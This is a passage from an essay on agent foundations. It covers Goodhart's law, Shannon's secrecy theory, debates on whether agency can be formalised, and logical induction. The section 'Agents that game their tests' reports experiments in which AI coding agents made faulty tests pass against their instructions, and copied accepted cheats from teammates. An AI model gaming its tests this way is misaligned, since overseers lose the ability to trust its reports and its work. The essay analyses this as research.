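Wentworth disagrees with the many people who conclude that Goodhart's law is unavoidable because every measure is an imperfect stand-in. He explains why with an example from security, in which engineers build secret equipment that gives off a faint radio signal. They design the equipment so that this signal has zero correlation with the signals inside, but an adversary still reads the secrets by applying more elaborate statistics to it.

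For example, suppose the internal signal X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the radio signal Y is X squared.

| X | Y | X × Y |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The correlation between X and Y is zero, because the average of X × Y minus the average of X times the average of Y is 0 − 0 × ⅔ = 0. But an eavesdropper who hears that Y is 0 knows that X is 0. Before listening, the eavesdropper has log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, of uncertainty about X. Y is 0 a third of the time, which leaves no uncertainty, and 1 the rest of the time, which leaves a choice between −1 and 1, or 1 bit. The average remaining uncertainty is about 0.67 bits, so listening to Y removes about 0.92 bits. It also doubles the chance of guessing X correctly, from one in three to two in three.

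The engineers could add a test for correlation between X squared and Y. That would catch this leak, but the adversary could look for a different pattern. Zero mutual information rules out every pattern, because it means that X and Y are independent. Whatever value of Y the eavesdropper receives, all three values of X remain equally likely, so even an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power would be right only one time in three. The optimisation pressure here is the adversary's search for a usable pattern, and the definition holds however long the search goes on.

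Wentworth would like something similar for human values, or for a "pointer" from which a machine could work them out. To show how this leads to questions about world models, he tries to formalise the statement that Alice wants an apple. One standard way to represent what she wants is a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Its inputs would be variables in Alice's model of the world. Those variables have to correspond to an actual apple, or Alice might only want certain signals from her senses. The diamond maker runs into the same difficulty.

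He also expects the definitions to support one another. In 1665 nobody could have defined force properly without also defining acceleration, and the law that force equals mass times acceleration is a large part of why physicists trust all three concepts. He therefore considers a definition robust if proofs and experiments show that whatever satisfies it also has the other properties people expect of the concept. Mutual information meets this standard, but the essay offers no definition of a goal that meets it.

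### Small errors and large ones

A reader objected that no measure can be perfect because real measurements are never exact. Wentworth replied with a short proof that small errors do little harm if they are small everywhere. Suppose a proxy never differs from the true value by more than e. Let A be the option that scores highest on the proxy, and B the option with the highest true value.

1. A's true value is at least A's score minus e.
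2. A's score is at least as high as B's, because A has the highest score.
3. B's score is at least B's true value minus e.

Together, these imply that A's true value is at least B's true value minus 2e. For example, suppose e is 1, the best option is worth 10 but scores 9, and another is worth 8.1 but scores 9.1. Someone who maximises the score picks the second and loses 1.9. Searching more options cannot push the loss above 2.

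If optimisation does great damage, the stand-in must have been badly wrong about at least one option. Weight is a fair guide to a factory's output while the factory makes ordinary nails, but a terrible one once it makes lumps of steel. Wentworth concludes that Goodhart problems come from a failure to generalise rather than from ordinary imprecision. A measure generalises if it stays accurate in situations unlike the ones where people checked it.

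A stand-in that leaves something out can easily fail in this way. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* analyses a model that Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell introduced in 2020. In its example, the true value of a state of the world is its happiness, x, plus its beauty, y. Neither can fall below zero, and limited resources mean that 2^x + 2^y can't exceed 20. The best possible state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. If people can measure only happiness and they maximise it, they get about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty.

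Whether this is a disaster depends on the starting point. A world with 3 of each falls from 6 to 4.25, but one with 2 of each rises from 4 to 4.25. Under the model's assumptions, maximising the stand-in drives every feature it ignores to the lowest possible level, because any resources spent on those features could go to the measured ones. Neth shows that the result is worse than doing nothing if some ignored feature is currently above its minimum and every achievable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. The theorem covers only where optimisation ends up, not how soon the harm begins.

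The obvious precaution is to let the system optimise until things start getting worse and then switch it off. Neth finds this plausible for public policy, where it requires only that people can tell whether things are improving. For AI, it also requires that the system let people switch it off. Wentworth's first problem undermines even the ability to tell whether things are improving, since a system trained on approval optimises how things look to the people judging them.

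The 2e bound is stricter than it needs to be. Suppose a stand-in's errors are unrelated to true value. If extreme errors are much rarer than extreme values, selecting hard for high scores will mostly yield high value. If extreme errors are much more common, it will mostly yield errors. Developers would still need to know how errors behave in extreme cases, where they have the least data.

### What worked before the theory

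Wentworth notes, against his own argument, that competition and reputation had largely solved the problem of making good nails long before economists had a mathematical theory of markets, and that people could see one-time pads were secure long before anyone proved it.

A one-time pad is a list of random binary digits, as long as the message, that the sender and receiver share in advance and use only once. The sender flips the digits of the message wherever the pad has a 1. If the message is 101 and the pad is 011, the sender transmits 110, and the receiver flips the same digits back.

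*Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (Shannon, 1949) contains a proof that this cipher is unbreakable. Shannon defined a cipher as perfectly secret if intercepting the encrypted text never changes the probability of any message. Equivalently, the encrypted text and the message have zero mutual information. Someone who intercepts 110 can work out which pad each possible message would require. For example, the message 000 requires the pad 110, 101 requires 011, and 111 requires 001. Each of the eight messages matches exactly one pad, and all pads are equally likely, so the intercepted text does not change the probability of any message.

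Shannon also proved that perfect secrecy needs at least as many possible keys as possible messages. With fewer keys, an interceptor could try every key and rule out any message that none of them produced. If the message could be any string of a million digits, the key must be at least a million digits long too. This is why most encryption isn't perfectly secret and relies instead on codes that would take too long to break.

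Wentworth's example is close to the original purpose of information theory. In his *Preface to Claude Shannon's A Mathematical Theory of Cryptography*, Diffie (2015) reports that a confidential paper Shannon wrote in 1945 contained everything in the 1949 paper and much of the 1948 one, and that Shannon was developing the concepts to support cryptography. It is therefore not very surprising that mutual information holds up against eavesdroppers. A definition made for one purpose that turned out to be robust in a very different one would be stronger evidence for Wentworth.

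He answers the objection about pads and markets by saying that people also got both wrong, repeatedly and often disastrously, because it is hard to see which parts of a working method are essential. One essential part of the one-time pad method is using each pad only once. Suppose a sender uses the pad 011 for both 101 and 110. The encrypted texts, 110 and 101, differ in the last two places, just as the messages do, because comparing them cancels out the pad. During the Second World War, Soviet printers duplicated some pad pages, and American and British codebreakers eventually read parts of roughly 3,000 messages.

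This supports Wentworth's claim that a method can fail without its users noticing. It gives less support to the claim that theory is the remedy, because cryptographers already knew not to reuse a pad. The Soviet Union also survived the mistake, as economies have survived market crashes. Wentworth's answer therefore depends heavily on the premise that alignment can't rely on trial and error. He says that without a robust definition, people might fail at alignment and not realise until it was too late.

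### What a guarantee leaves out

*TEMPEST*, a declassified history from the US National Security Agency, describes how the American armed forces discovered during the same war that a one-time pad can leak even when used correctly. The Army and Navy encrypted teleprinter messages with one-time tapes, using a mixing machine bought from Bell. While testing one of these machines, a Bell researcher noticed that a spike appeared on an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory each time the machine advanced. He could read the original message from the spikes.

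The Army's Signal Corps doubted that an enemy could do this in practice. Bell therefore put engineers in a building in New York about 80 feet from a Signal Corps code centre. They recorded signals for about an hour, and three or four hours later they had about 75% of the text the centre had been encrypting. Bell then built a shielded machine, but it overheated and was hard to maintain, so the Signal Corps rejected it and instead told commanders to control an area about 100 feet across around their equipment. People forgot about the leak until the CIA rediscovered it in 1951. Later investigators found that cipher machines also leaked through power lines and sound.

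Shannon's theorem held for these machines, and the encrypted text revealed nothing. But the theorem doesn't cover radio signals that the machines themselves emit. The evolved circuit that picked up a nearby computer's signal also used a physical effect that nobody had included in the model. A more capable AI system could find physical effects that its designers have never thought of.

Checking each known channel separately is not enough either. Suppose a secret digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a machine's radio signal is another such digit, independent of the secret. The machine's power use is high if the two digits differ and low if they match. Neither the radio signal nor the power use alone reveals anything about the secret, but together they reveal it completely. The engineers need zero mutual information between the secret and everything an adversary can observe, taken together.

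A reader who defended Wentworth accepted that a guarantee leaves such gaps, but thought the definition still helps engineers organise their defences. Once they know that a machine gives off radio waves, they can use the definition to work out exactly what a fix has to achieve. A proof also lists its assumptions, so they know what to check. This benefit is real but smaller than the original example suggested, because the definition no longer protects against an adversary who is better than the engineers at finding new channels.

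Another objection is that nobody can confirm that mutual information is exactly zero. Suppose two people each toss a fair coin three times and both get heads, heads, tails. A calculation from those results alone gives 0.92 bits of mutual information, the same as the leaking radio, even though the coins are independent. More data would shrink the error but never remove it. In a physical device, some tiny influence also almost always gets through.

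Wentworth answered that engineers don't have to measure independence from outside, because they can design for it. Programmers regularly write programs that stop, even though no program can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. The critic replied that programmers can read a program's code, whereas nobody has a complete description of a physical device. But a very small leak may be good enough. If a device leaks a thousandth of a bit per message, with fresh noise each time, an eavesdropper needs at least 128,000 messages to learn a 128-bit key, and engineers can change the key before then. The definition remains useful when its conditions only nearly hold, as one would expect from the 2e argument.

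The most serious difficulty is that the example is about keeping an adversary out. In alignment, this corresponds to containing an AI that already wants the wrong thing, while agent foundations researchers hope to build one that wants the right thing. A defender of the approach replied that a system on people's side would help correct small flaws instead of exploiting them, so its designers wouldn't need perfect definitions. The defender conceded that Wentworth had given no argument that people could achieve alignment by guessing such definitions.

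Secrecy is also easier to define than alignment. The engineers want two signals to have no relation to each other, which they can state without knowing what either signal means. Alignment requires a particular relation between a system's goals and what people want, so a definition has to refer to the content of both. High mutual information between them would not be enough, since a system that reliably did the opposite of what people wanted would also have it.

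### Agents that game their tests

Recent experiments show AI systems exploiting the measure people use to score them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which 20,111 AI agents worked on programming problems. Each problem normally came with one faulty test that every correct program failed. Agents had instructions not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing a program that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

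When agents worked alone under the basic instructions, 7% cheated. In one experiment, Vaid told agents working alone that the system would label code as accepted if it passed the visible tests, and 30 of 68 cheated. Of the 68 agents in teams who were not told this, 4 cheated. Seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record had a larger effect, and 94% of the agents who saw one cheated too. When an AI reviewer judged the work instead, it rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too.

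These results support Wentworth's starting point. Passing the tests was a stand-in for writing correct code, and many agents pursued the stand-in when the two conflicted, although their instructions forbade it. But Vaid did not vary optimisation pressure. The models' parameters stayed fixed, and Vaid changed the information that agents had about their teammates and about how the system accepted work. The experiments therefore can't show that a measure fails as training optimises for it more strongly. The problems also came from ImpossibleBench, a set in which one test is always wrong, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results don't show how often agents would start cheating in ordinary work.

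The results provide even less evidence about the remedy. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure that honest agents' warnings reach the team before the system accepts a cheat. Neither measure requires a theory of agency. The instructions already explained clearly what counted as cheating, so a more exact definition would not obviously have helped unless developers could also get the agents to act on it.

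One model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated. When it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. So at least one developer did not need a robust definition of a goal to produce a model that avoids this kind of cheating. But Vaid notes that in a study with a different setting, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's models did. By Wentworth's reasoning, developers would also need to know whether the good behaviour continues in untested situations.

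## Whether agency can have a founding theory

An exact definition of a goal is possible only if mathematics can describe goals and the agents that have them. Wentworth and Altair think it can. Others doubt it, and this disagreement underlies most of the dispute over agent foundations.

### Momentum and fitness

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, gave the best-known statement of this doubt in 2018. He compared momentum, evolutionary fitness and intelligence, three properties that people use to predict how things behave. At everyday speeds, an object's momentum is its mass times its velocity, so a 1,000-kilogram car at 20 metres per second has as much momentum as a 2,000-kilogram car at 10, whatever their other differences.

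Fitness is roughly the number of descendants an organism can expect to leave. Biology makes little sense without this concept, but no biologist can write down a simple equation for it in terms of a few basic traits. Ngo thought nobody ever would, because fitness depends on the organism's entire body, genes and environment. For example, white fur hides a hare in snow but makes it easy to spot once the snow melts.

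Ngo thought intelligence was more like fitness than like momentum, which has a simple, exact theory. He called the opposite view, that intelligence has such a theory, "realism about rationality". A wiki page on the debate, *Something like realism about rationality*, dates the phrase to September 2018 and notes that people don't agree on what the disagreement is.

His main reason was that intelligence is messy in humans, animals and neural networks. People can handle tasks that evolution never prepared them for, but that need not mean intelligence has a simple core. Animals can likewise be fit in environments that are new to them, yet fitness is still hard to formalise. AIXI didn't change his mind, because it works by brute force. He thought it was no more a simple theory of intelligence than physics is a simple theory of biology.

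Ngo also worried about extrapolation. Treating people as agents with consistent beliefs and goals works well enough in daily life. Applied to something far more intelligent, the same description might fail only in extreme cases, as Newton's physics does at very high speeds, or it might be as useless as a cave dweller's intuitions about outer space. Ngo said he was mostly explaining his position, not justifying it. The messiness of the examples doesn't settle much, since weather is also messy and the equations for moving air are exact.

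### Would a theory like evolution be enough?

Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, accepted the comparison with fitness but denied that it hurt his case. Biologists consider fitness very important although they have no formula for it. Before Darwin, they could see similarities across all kinds of animals but had no good explanation for them. Demski thinks researchers can see similar patterns across agents, and that telling them not to look for a theory is like telling those biologists that they didn't need a theory of evolution.

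Evolution has exact mathematics as well. Daniel Filan, an AI researcher who took part in the debate, gave the Price equation as an example. If offspring inherit a trait unchanged, the equation says that

change in the trait's average = covariance of fitness and the trait ÷ average fitness

Suppose half the hares in a population have a trait, scored as 1, and leave three offspring each. The other half lack it, score 0 and leave one each. Average fitness is 2, and the covariance is 1.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. The equation gives a rise of 0.25, from 50% of hares to 75%. Counting gives the same answer, because three of every four offspring have the trait.

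The equation applies to any organism, but a biologist has to count the offspring first, because the equation can't predict from a hare's anatomy how many young it will leave. So Ngo and Demski can both be right. A theory of agency might contain exact laws relating goals, knowledge and success, yet give no way to calculate a particular system's goals from its construction. That would be a serious gap for alignment, since Wentworth hopes to inspect a trained system and determine its goals.

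### Exact theories of messy things

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on agent foundations, thought most of Ngo's objections were wrong. She argued that we expect a fairly simple theory of how planets form continents, covering which shapes are possible and which are likely, even though nobody expects a simple equation for the coastline of Africa, which is one arbitrary continent of many possible ones. In her view, the human brain is like Africa, the product of countless accidents, and a theory of intelligence would describe the range of possible minds while leaving out most of what is peculiar to ours.

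Kosoy went further and argued that such a theory has to exist. People use reason to find the laws of physics, so she considers the principles of reasoning even more basic than physics, and she thinks basic things tend to have simple theories. Ngo wasn't convinced. He pointed out that people can use mathematics to analyse noughts and crosses, but mathematics is much more complicated than the game. Kosoy's claim that messy things can have exact theories is easier to defend. She gave the example of computational learning theory, in which researchers prove how well a program can generalise from examples.

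Suppose a program has to recognise spam and considers 1,000 possible rules, one of which is always right. It discards any rule that gets an example wrong. A rule that is wrong about more than 5% of emails has less than a 0.95^225 chance of surviving 225 random examples, or about 1 in 100,000. There are at most 1,000 such rules, so the chance that any of them survives is below 1%. After 225 examples, the program can therefore pick any remaining rule, with at least a 99% chance that its error rate is no higher than 5%. The proof doesn't depend on what the rules are, so it would work equally well for medical scans.

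The guarantee assumes that future emails come from the same source as the examples, but the worry in alignment is largely about new situations. The guarantee also weakens as the number of rules grows. A neural network with a million 32-bit parameters has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, and by the same calculation, guaranteeing its performance would take more than 400 million examples. Real networks of that size often learn well from far fewer. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, said that as far as he knew, theories of deep learning gave tight guarantees only in special cases.

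One commenter objected that algorithms don't get simpler as they get better. The standard method of multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ multiplications. A faster method needs about n^2.8, because it multiplies 2-by-2 blocks with seven multiplications instead of eight. Methods that need only about n^2.4 are far more complicated. If intelligence follows the same pattern, the best minds may be too complicated for anyone to prove much about them.

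Kosoy answered that a theory doesn't have to describe every method. There may be a best possible exponent that some understandable algorithm reaches, or there may be an endless series of faster and more complicated algorithms. She expects that mathematicians could prove which is true, and that a theory of intelligence could similarly describe how performance depends on complexity and computing time.

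Ngo granted that learning theory was evidence against his view. But he thought it had played no important part in the success of deep learning, and might be like the mathematics of evolution, which is true but doesn't help anyone build a better bird. Kosoy preferred a comparison with cryptography. People used codes for thousands of years with almost no theory, and in the 1960s a sceptic could easily have called the subject too messy to have one. Cryptographers now trace the security of many different systems to a few conjectures about which problems are hard for computers to solve.

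Cryptography is a better precedent than birds, since cryptographers also have to defend against opponents who search for flaws. But nobody writes a trained network's reasoning the way cryptographers write the ciphers they analyse.

### What else must hold

Shah's doubts were mostly about whether a theory of agency would be useful. He listed three things that MIRI's researchers seemed to believe: that people can learn more than they already know about rational agents, that this will help them build AI systems they understand better, and that this will happen soon enough to affect real systems. Shah agreed with the first, partly agreed with the second and rejected the third. *Something like realism about rationality* therefore separates him from Ngo, who in 2018 doubted that there was a theory to find.

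Shah's argument about usefulness is that only very precise theories can support many layers built on top of them. A programmer who writes x + y in Python can rely on getting the sum without knowing how the chip adds. Engineers build search engines on many layers of this kind, and nobody could explain a search engine purely in terms of the logic gates at the bottom. A less precise theory can still support conclusions about things directly connected to it. Doctors can conclude from the theory of evolution, for example, that overusing antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria. Shah thinks advanced AI is at least two layers above MIRI's theories, because researchers would have to apply the theories to machine learning and then apply the result to a particular system.

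Errors build up from layer to layer. If each layer works as expected 90% of the time and the failures are independent, ten layers will all work only about 35% of the time. Filan replied that designers can allow for this. A computer can keep running when some of its transistors fail, because its higher layers tolerate some faults. But designers can plan for faults only if they know roughly how common those faults are, so this works best for a theory that estimates its own errors.

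Demski agreed that the precision of the theory was a real point of disagreement, but said that security requires an argument resting on a few assumptions, each very likely to be true, rather than accurate predictions of everything a system will do. Shah answered that those assumptions would have to be about the system people actually build, and that a theory of ideal agents would not make anyone confident of them.

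Demski was also pessimistic about timing. He was even more pessimistic about making AI safe without a theory, so he worked on the assumption that one could be developed in time. This is a reasonable way to choose a research topic, but it gives no reason to believe the theory exists.

### Intelligence in the limit

By 2020 Ngo had decided that his original contrast mixed up two kinds of understanding. Engineers can learn how electricity functions by relating voltage, current and resistance in a circuit, even if they don't know what electricity is. If they also know its nature, the movement of electrons in a wire, they can understand cases that would puzzle someone who knows only the circuit laws. Ngo had assumed that MIRI was studying how intelligence functions. Demski's reply persuaded him that MIRI was trying to understand its nature, and he accepted that this was worth knowing.

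Ngo still doubted the method. AIXI and much of decision theory describe what happens as intelligence increases without limit. Einstein learned a great deal by thinking about the highest possible speed, but Ngo saw no equivalent for fitness. A biologist would learn little about evolution from imagining an organism that lives forever or leaves infinitely many offspring, and "perfect fitness" may not mean anything. If perfect rationality is equally meaningless, a good theory of intelligence could leave out the case MIRI studied most. Ngo thought the way to find such a theory was to study how existing intelligence works.

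Demski partly agreed, and his own research was moving away from the ideal case. But he thought Ngo had misclassified some of MIRI's work. Logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them, concerns how reasoners with limited computing power improve over time. Embedded agency concerns agents smaller than the world they live in.

Demski admitted that researchers had started with ideal rationality and then tried to make it more realistic, and that logical induction still needs enormous computing power. Ngo replied that if the starting point is incoherent, adding limits to it won't achieve much. Demski thought the starting point had already proved useful, because probabilities and expected values help gamblers and statisticians who are nothing like ideal reasoners. He also said he had not properly answered Ngo's distinction between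 function and nature.

### Ngo changes his mind

In October 2025 Ngo wrote in a comment on *Agent foundations* that his position had changed dramatically over several years, and he now held something very close to realism about rationality. He thought researchers should treat sociology, ethics and related subjects much more like physics. When someone asked whether he had written up the change, he linked to the closest thing he had. His other writing gives a fair idea of his reasons.

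In Filan's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), Ngo said that nobody yet understood what general intelligence was, but he hoped for a precise concept of it. He pointed out that the industrial revolution vastly increased people's ability to use energy before anyone had a precise concept of energy, and he mentioned computation and information as notions that became precise in the same way. In *Defining alignment research* (2024), Ngo expected big breakthroughs in alignment to be relatively simple and easy to recognise, like new theories in physics. He also compared AI researchers who study only behaviour with the mid-twentieth-century psychologists who refused to study the mind, although psychology eventually had to study both.

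In 2025 he described the single theory he was looking for, which he expected to cover every scale because parts of a person's mind, whole people, companies and countries all seemed to him to pursue goals in similar ways. He didn't think the standard theory, in which an ideal agent maximises its expected utility, could do this. Under assumptions that seem reasonable, the economist John Harsanyi proved that if several such agents combine into one, the new agent must maximise a weighted average of their utilities.

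Suppose Alice and Bob combine in this way, with a weight of 0.6 for Alice and 0.4 for Bob. They have ten cakes, and each values every cake equally. The options score as follows.

| Division | Score |
|---|---|
| All ten cakes to Alice | 6 |
| Five each | 5 |
| All ten cakes to Bob | 4 |

The combined agent gives Alice everything. With equal weights, every division scores 5, so the smallest bribe could decide which one it picks. No choice of weights makes it prefer a fair split. Real people solve the problem easily by letting one cut and the other choose. Ngo therefore wants a theory in which an agent consists of smaller agents that bargain, vote and trade with one another. However, the example depends on the tenth cake being worth as much as the first. If each extra cake is worth less than the one before, equal weights favour sharing.

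His change of mind is therefore smaller than it sounds. In 2018 he objected to the idea that a rational agent must have perfectly consistent preferences, and in his new theory, which he called a set of half-formed ideas, every agent has conflict built into it. The difference is that he now expects an exact theory of such agents. This supports the premise that agency can have a founding theory, but not the particular mathematics he used to criticise. One critic thinks that a theory for every scale might predict how far ahead companies plan, but not how millions of people manage to build a country with a space programme.

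Experience with language models also seems to have influenced him. In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, Ngo (2026) argues that alignment researchers' concepts described these models better than mainstream machine learning's did. Machine learning researchers expected people to set an AI's goal through a numerical reward, so the idea of instructing it in English made little sense to them. Ngo says the same of "situational awareness", a system's knowledge of its own circumstances. He also praises the work of MIRI's former agent foundations team. But neither instruction in English nor situational awareness is a mathematical concept. Their success shows that thinking about agents can produce useful ideas before there is evidence for them, but a founding theory would have to do much more.

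### Is computation a special case?

Altair's main precedent is computation, which the anonymous critic of *Agent foundations* suspects was a "one-off". The critic cites Conor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company, for examples of intuitive notions that nobody has formalised neatly. Comparing agency to computation assumes that agency is one of the exceptions that can be formalised neatly.

Agency also has no result comparable to the equivalence of Church's and Turing's definitions. Ngo names expected utility maximisation and active inference as two leading candidates for a theory of agency. Active inference comes from neuroscience and treats a goal as a prediction held so firmly that the system acts to make it come true. Ngo says it includes expected utility maximisation as a special case if the value of gathering information is ignored, so the two theories partly agree. But he thinks neither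 is satisfactory.

Mateusz Bagiński, another commenter, found Altair's comparison with computation helpful but suggested that agents might be more like the subjects of complex systems research. Researchers in that field prove some neat results, but they can predict some behaviour only by observing or simulating it. Bagiński's example of a neat result is Kleiber's law, by which an animal's energy use grows roughly as its mass to the power of ¾. An animal 10,000 times heavier than another uses only about 1,000 times as much energy. Geoffrey West and colleagues later derived the law from the branching networks that carry supplies around the body. They knew what they had to explain because biologists had already measured the pattern.

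Neither Kosoy nor Demski would be surprised if predicting exactly what an agent will do required simulating it. Kosoy considers this almost a tautology, since any program that made such a prediction would in effect be the same agent. She wants a theory that sorts agents by their general properties, and Demski wants to predict an agent's behaviour in broad strokes before building it. The complex systems view is a problem for them only if safety depends on a property, such as whether a system will accept correction, that nobody can predict without a simulation.

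*We are confused about agency*, an essay from within agent foundations research, compares agency with biological life. Living things share some principles, such as evolution, and some limits, such as those of thermodynamics, but they work through many mechanisms. The author thinks agency is similar. Economics, statistics, game theory and other fields already supply most of the concepts, and the author is about 65% confident that "confused" is the wrong word for the current understanding of agency. The author sees no reason to expect one elegant theory of agents with limited computing power, and thinks different theories may suit different aspects of them.

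Ngo replied that the standard theory has anomalies, as physics did before Einstein, and that these are clues to a better theory. The author answered that people remember Einstein because he replaced one elegant theory with another, and that most science outside physics doesn't develop that way. Another commenter argued that a theory of limited agents should turn into the theory of ideal agents as the limits are relaxed. That is true but, as the author said, it shows only what a clean theory would look like if there were one.

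Tsvi Benson-Tilsen pointed out that biologists before Darwin also had an extensive literature. Even in 1900, biologists didn't know about the networks by which genes switch one another on and off, and had no idea they were missing them. People who lack a fundamental concept usually can't tell, so a large literature is weak evidence either way about whether agency has a deeper theory.

A proposal from June 2026 would settle whether agency can have a founding theory by using a method from Immanuel Kant. Kant argued that there are only three concepts of God, each at a different level of abstraction from the facts of our universe, and that none has enough content to support a proof that God exists. A critic of agent foundations could similarly list every level at which agency can be defined and show that no definition at any level has enough content for the proofs that alignment needs.

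Computation has such levels. At the top is everything that a Turing machine can compute. Below that are the classes of problem that need different amounts of time, then the classes that are practical in our universe, and finally what actual chips do. For agency, AIXI is near the top, since it would work in any computable universe, and Ngo complained in 2018 that a theory at that level explains little about the minds below. Nobody has carried out the full refutation. More than a decade of work without a founding theory counts somewhat against the premise, but Gallager's codes and Darwin's theory both took longer than that to be accepted or found.

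### A thermostat, an ant colony and a language model

A commenter on *We are confused about agency* asked which of 20 systems were agents. The author said yes to a nematode worm, a swarm of ants, Amazon and Anthropic's model Claude, and no to evolution, and called a thermostat either a very weak agent or not one. The author regards agents as an "empirical cluster", a group of things that resemble one another without a sharp boundary. A founding theory would need to draw a sharper boundary or explain why it doesn't have to.

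A thermostat seems to count as an agent because it has a goal of sorts, such as 20°C, and a tiny model of whether the room is too cold. Under active inference, it "predicts" 20°C and acts to make that true. A commenter on *Decomposing agency capabilities without desires* makes a similar point about a bacterium, which would be hard to exclude from active inference because it keeps its internal state steady. Another commenter, on *We are confused about agency*, asks whether any theory can rule out physics itself as an agent, since moving objects follow paths that minimize a quantity called the action, at least over short distances.

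Anything maximises some utility function, namely the one that assigns 1 to whatever the thing does and 0 to everything else. A useful definition of agency has to exclude descriptions that add nothing. One test is to change the circumstances. If the heater breaks, a person who wants a warm room will close the window or light a fire, but a thermostat will only keep switching the heater on. So saying that the thermostat wants 20°C predicts no more than saying that it switches the heater on below 20°C. This case does little to weaken the premise, because agency could be a matter of degree, and a measure of it could give a thermostat a value close to zero, just as entropy can be zero.

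An ant colony is a harder case. Many ants leave a scent as they walk and prefer to follow stronger scents. Ants on a shorter route to food return sooner, so scent builds up faster there and more ants follow it. The colony finds the short route although no ant compares routes. Part of the colony's model of the world is the scent on the ground, outside any ant's body, so it is unclear where the agent ends and its surroundings begin.

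If we describe an ant colony as wanting food, we can predict much of its behavior, including what it will do if someone blocks its route. But army ants that lose their trail sometimes follow one another in a circle until they die. Nobody could predict this from the colony's goal, though a simulation of the ants' rules would show it. So the goal description fails in an unusual situation, which is where alignment researchers most need goal descriptions to hold. A theory of agency would have to identify when such descriptions stop being reliable, and none of the candidates does so for ants.

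With a language model, it isn't obvious which thing is the agent. It could be the trained network, the character it plays in a conversation, or the network together with software that lets it use tools and act repeatedly. In the list's answers, both Claude alone and Claude inside such software count as agents. One commenter would say that neither does, because an agent must maintain itself and set its own goals. On this view, both are tools, and whether they will accept correction is no more a concern than it is for a hammer.

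A single network can also behave as though it had different goals. Agents in Vaid's experiments were far more likely to cheat after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Describing this as one goal that depends on circumstances is no simpler than describing the behaviour itself if the description has to list what the model does in each circumstance. Ngo thinks some of the most original work on these models studies them as characters, or "personas". In the comments on Ngo's essay, the researcher leogao was not convinced that such work had produced anything of value.

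*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) nonetheless treats a language model's agency as something people could measure and limit. It draws on an earlier dashboard with sliders that adjust a model's internal representation of its user's age, gender, education and social status. With a similar control for agency, regulators could set lower limits for riskier uses and a ceiling for all systems, and insurers could base premiums on the measurements. This could work without a founding theory, as long as the measurements reliably predicted harm. But a regulator would first have to decide whether to measure the network, the character or the whole assembly, and each could give a different result.

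## Theorems about agents measured against Shannon's

Researchers have already proved theorems about agents, whether or not agency can have a founding theory. Shannon supplied four things to measure these theorems against: a quantity that anyone can calculate, a proof of what is achievable, a proof of what is not, and a target for practical work. This section looks closely at three results, which concern how an agent should reason about mathematics, what a capable agent must know about its surroundings, and when two observers share a concept. Some papers from 2026 also explicitly claim to fill Shannon's role.

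### Logical induction

Probability theory doesn't allow for uncertainty about mathematics. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows logically from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. A statement can't be less probable than another statement that implies it, so a perfect probabilistic reasoner would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2 without calculating anything. Real reasoners have limited time, so they need a different standard for sensible guesses. An AI system that reasons about computer programs, or about itself, would need such a standard constantly.

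*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) proposed a standard based on betting. It treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a reasoner who thinks it 50% likely must buy and sell shares at 50 cents. Each day the reasoner posts new prices, a theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements, and traders place orders. A trader is any program that computes its orders in polynomial time, meaning its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

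Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has spent at most $5 by then. Every later share costs 50 cents and pays $1, so the profits grow without limit although the trader never risked more than $5. Garrabrant and colleagues say that such a trader exploits the reasoner. A trader can also profit without knowing which statements are true. Suppose it has been proved that at least one of two statements is true, but neither has been proved individually. Ten shares in one at 20 cents each and ten in the other at 30 cents each together cost $5 and must be worth at least $10.

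A logical inductor is a reasoner that no such trader can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable one exists, whatever theorem prover supplies the proofs. Their construction works roughly like this:

1. For any one trader, the reasoner can find prices at which that trader makes almost nothing. This requires the trader's orders to change smoothly with the price. Between a price at which it buys and a price at which it sells, there is then one at which it does neither.
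2. A program can list all the traders and combine them into one, bringing in more of them each day. It limits each trader's budget and gives later ones less weight, so the total losses stay bounded. If any single trader could exploit the reasoner, the combination could too.
3. Each day, the reasoner sets its prices against the combination, which never makes more than a small total profit. So no trader on the list can exploit the reasoner.

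Smooth trading also deals with the paradox of a statement that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. If a trader could buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at any other, no price would be stable. If the trader instead buys less and less as the price nears 50 cents, the price can settle.

The standard has many consequences that nobody built into it. Garrabrant and colleagues listed 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted in such a reasoner. They designed their algorithm to have only two, computability and resistance to exploitation, and found that ten others followed. For example, if the digits of π are hard to predict, a logical inductor learns to give a probability of about 10% to the claim that a given distant digit is a 7. It can also assign high probability to true statements before the theorem prover proves them. If a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or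 2, a logical inductor learns to expect this for each new input long before anyone could finish running the program on it. This is a good definition when judged by its implications, as Shannon judged his own measure.

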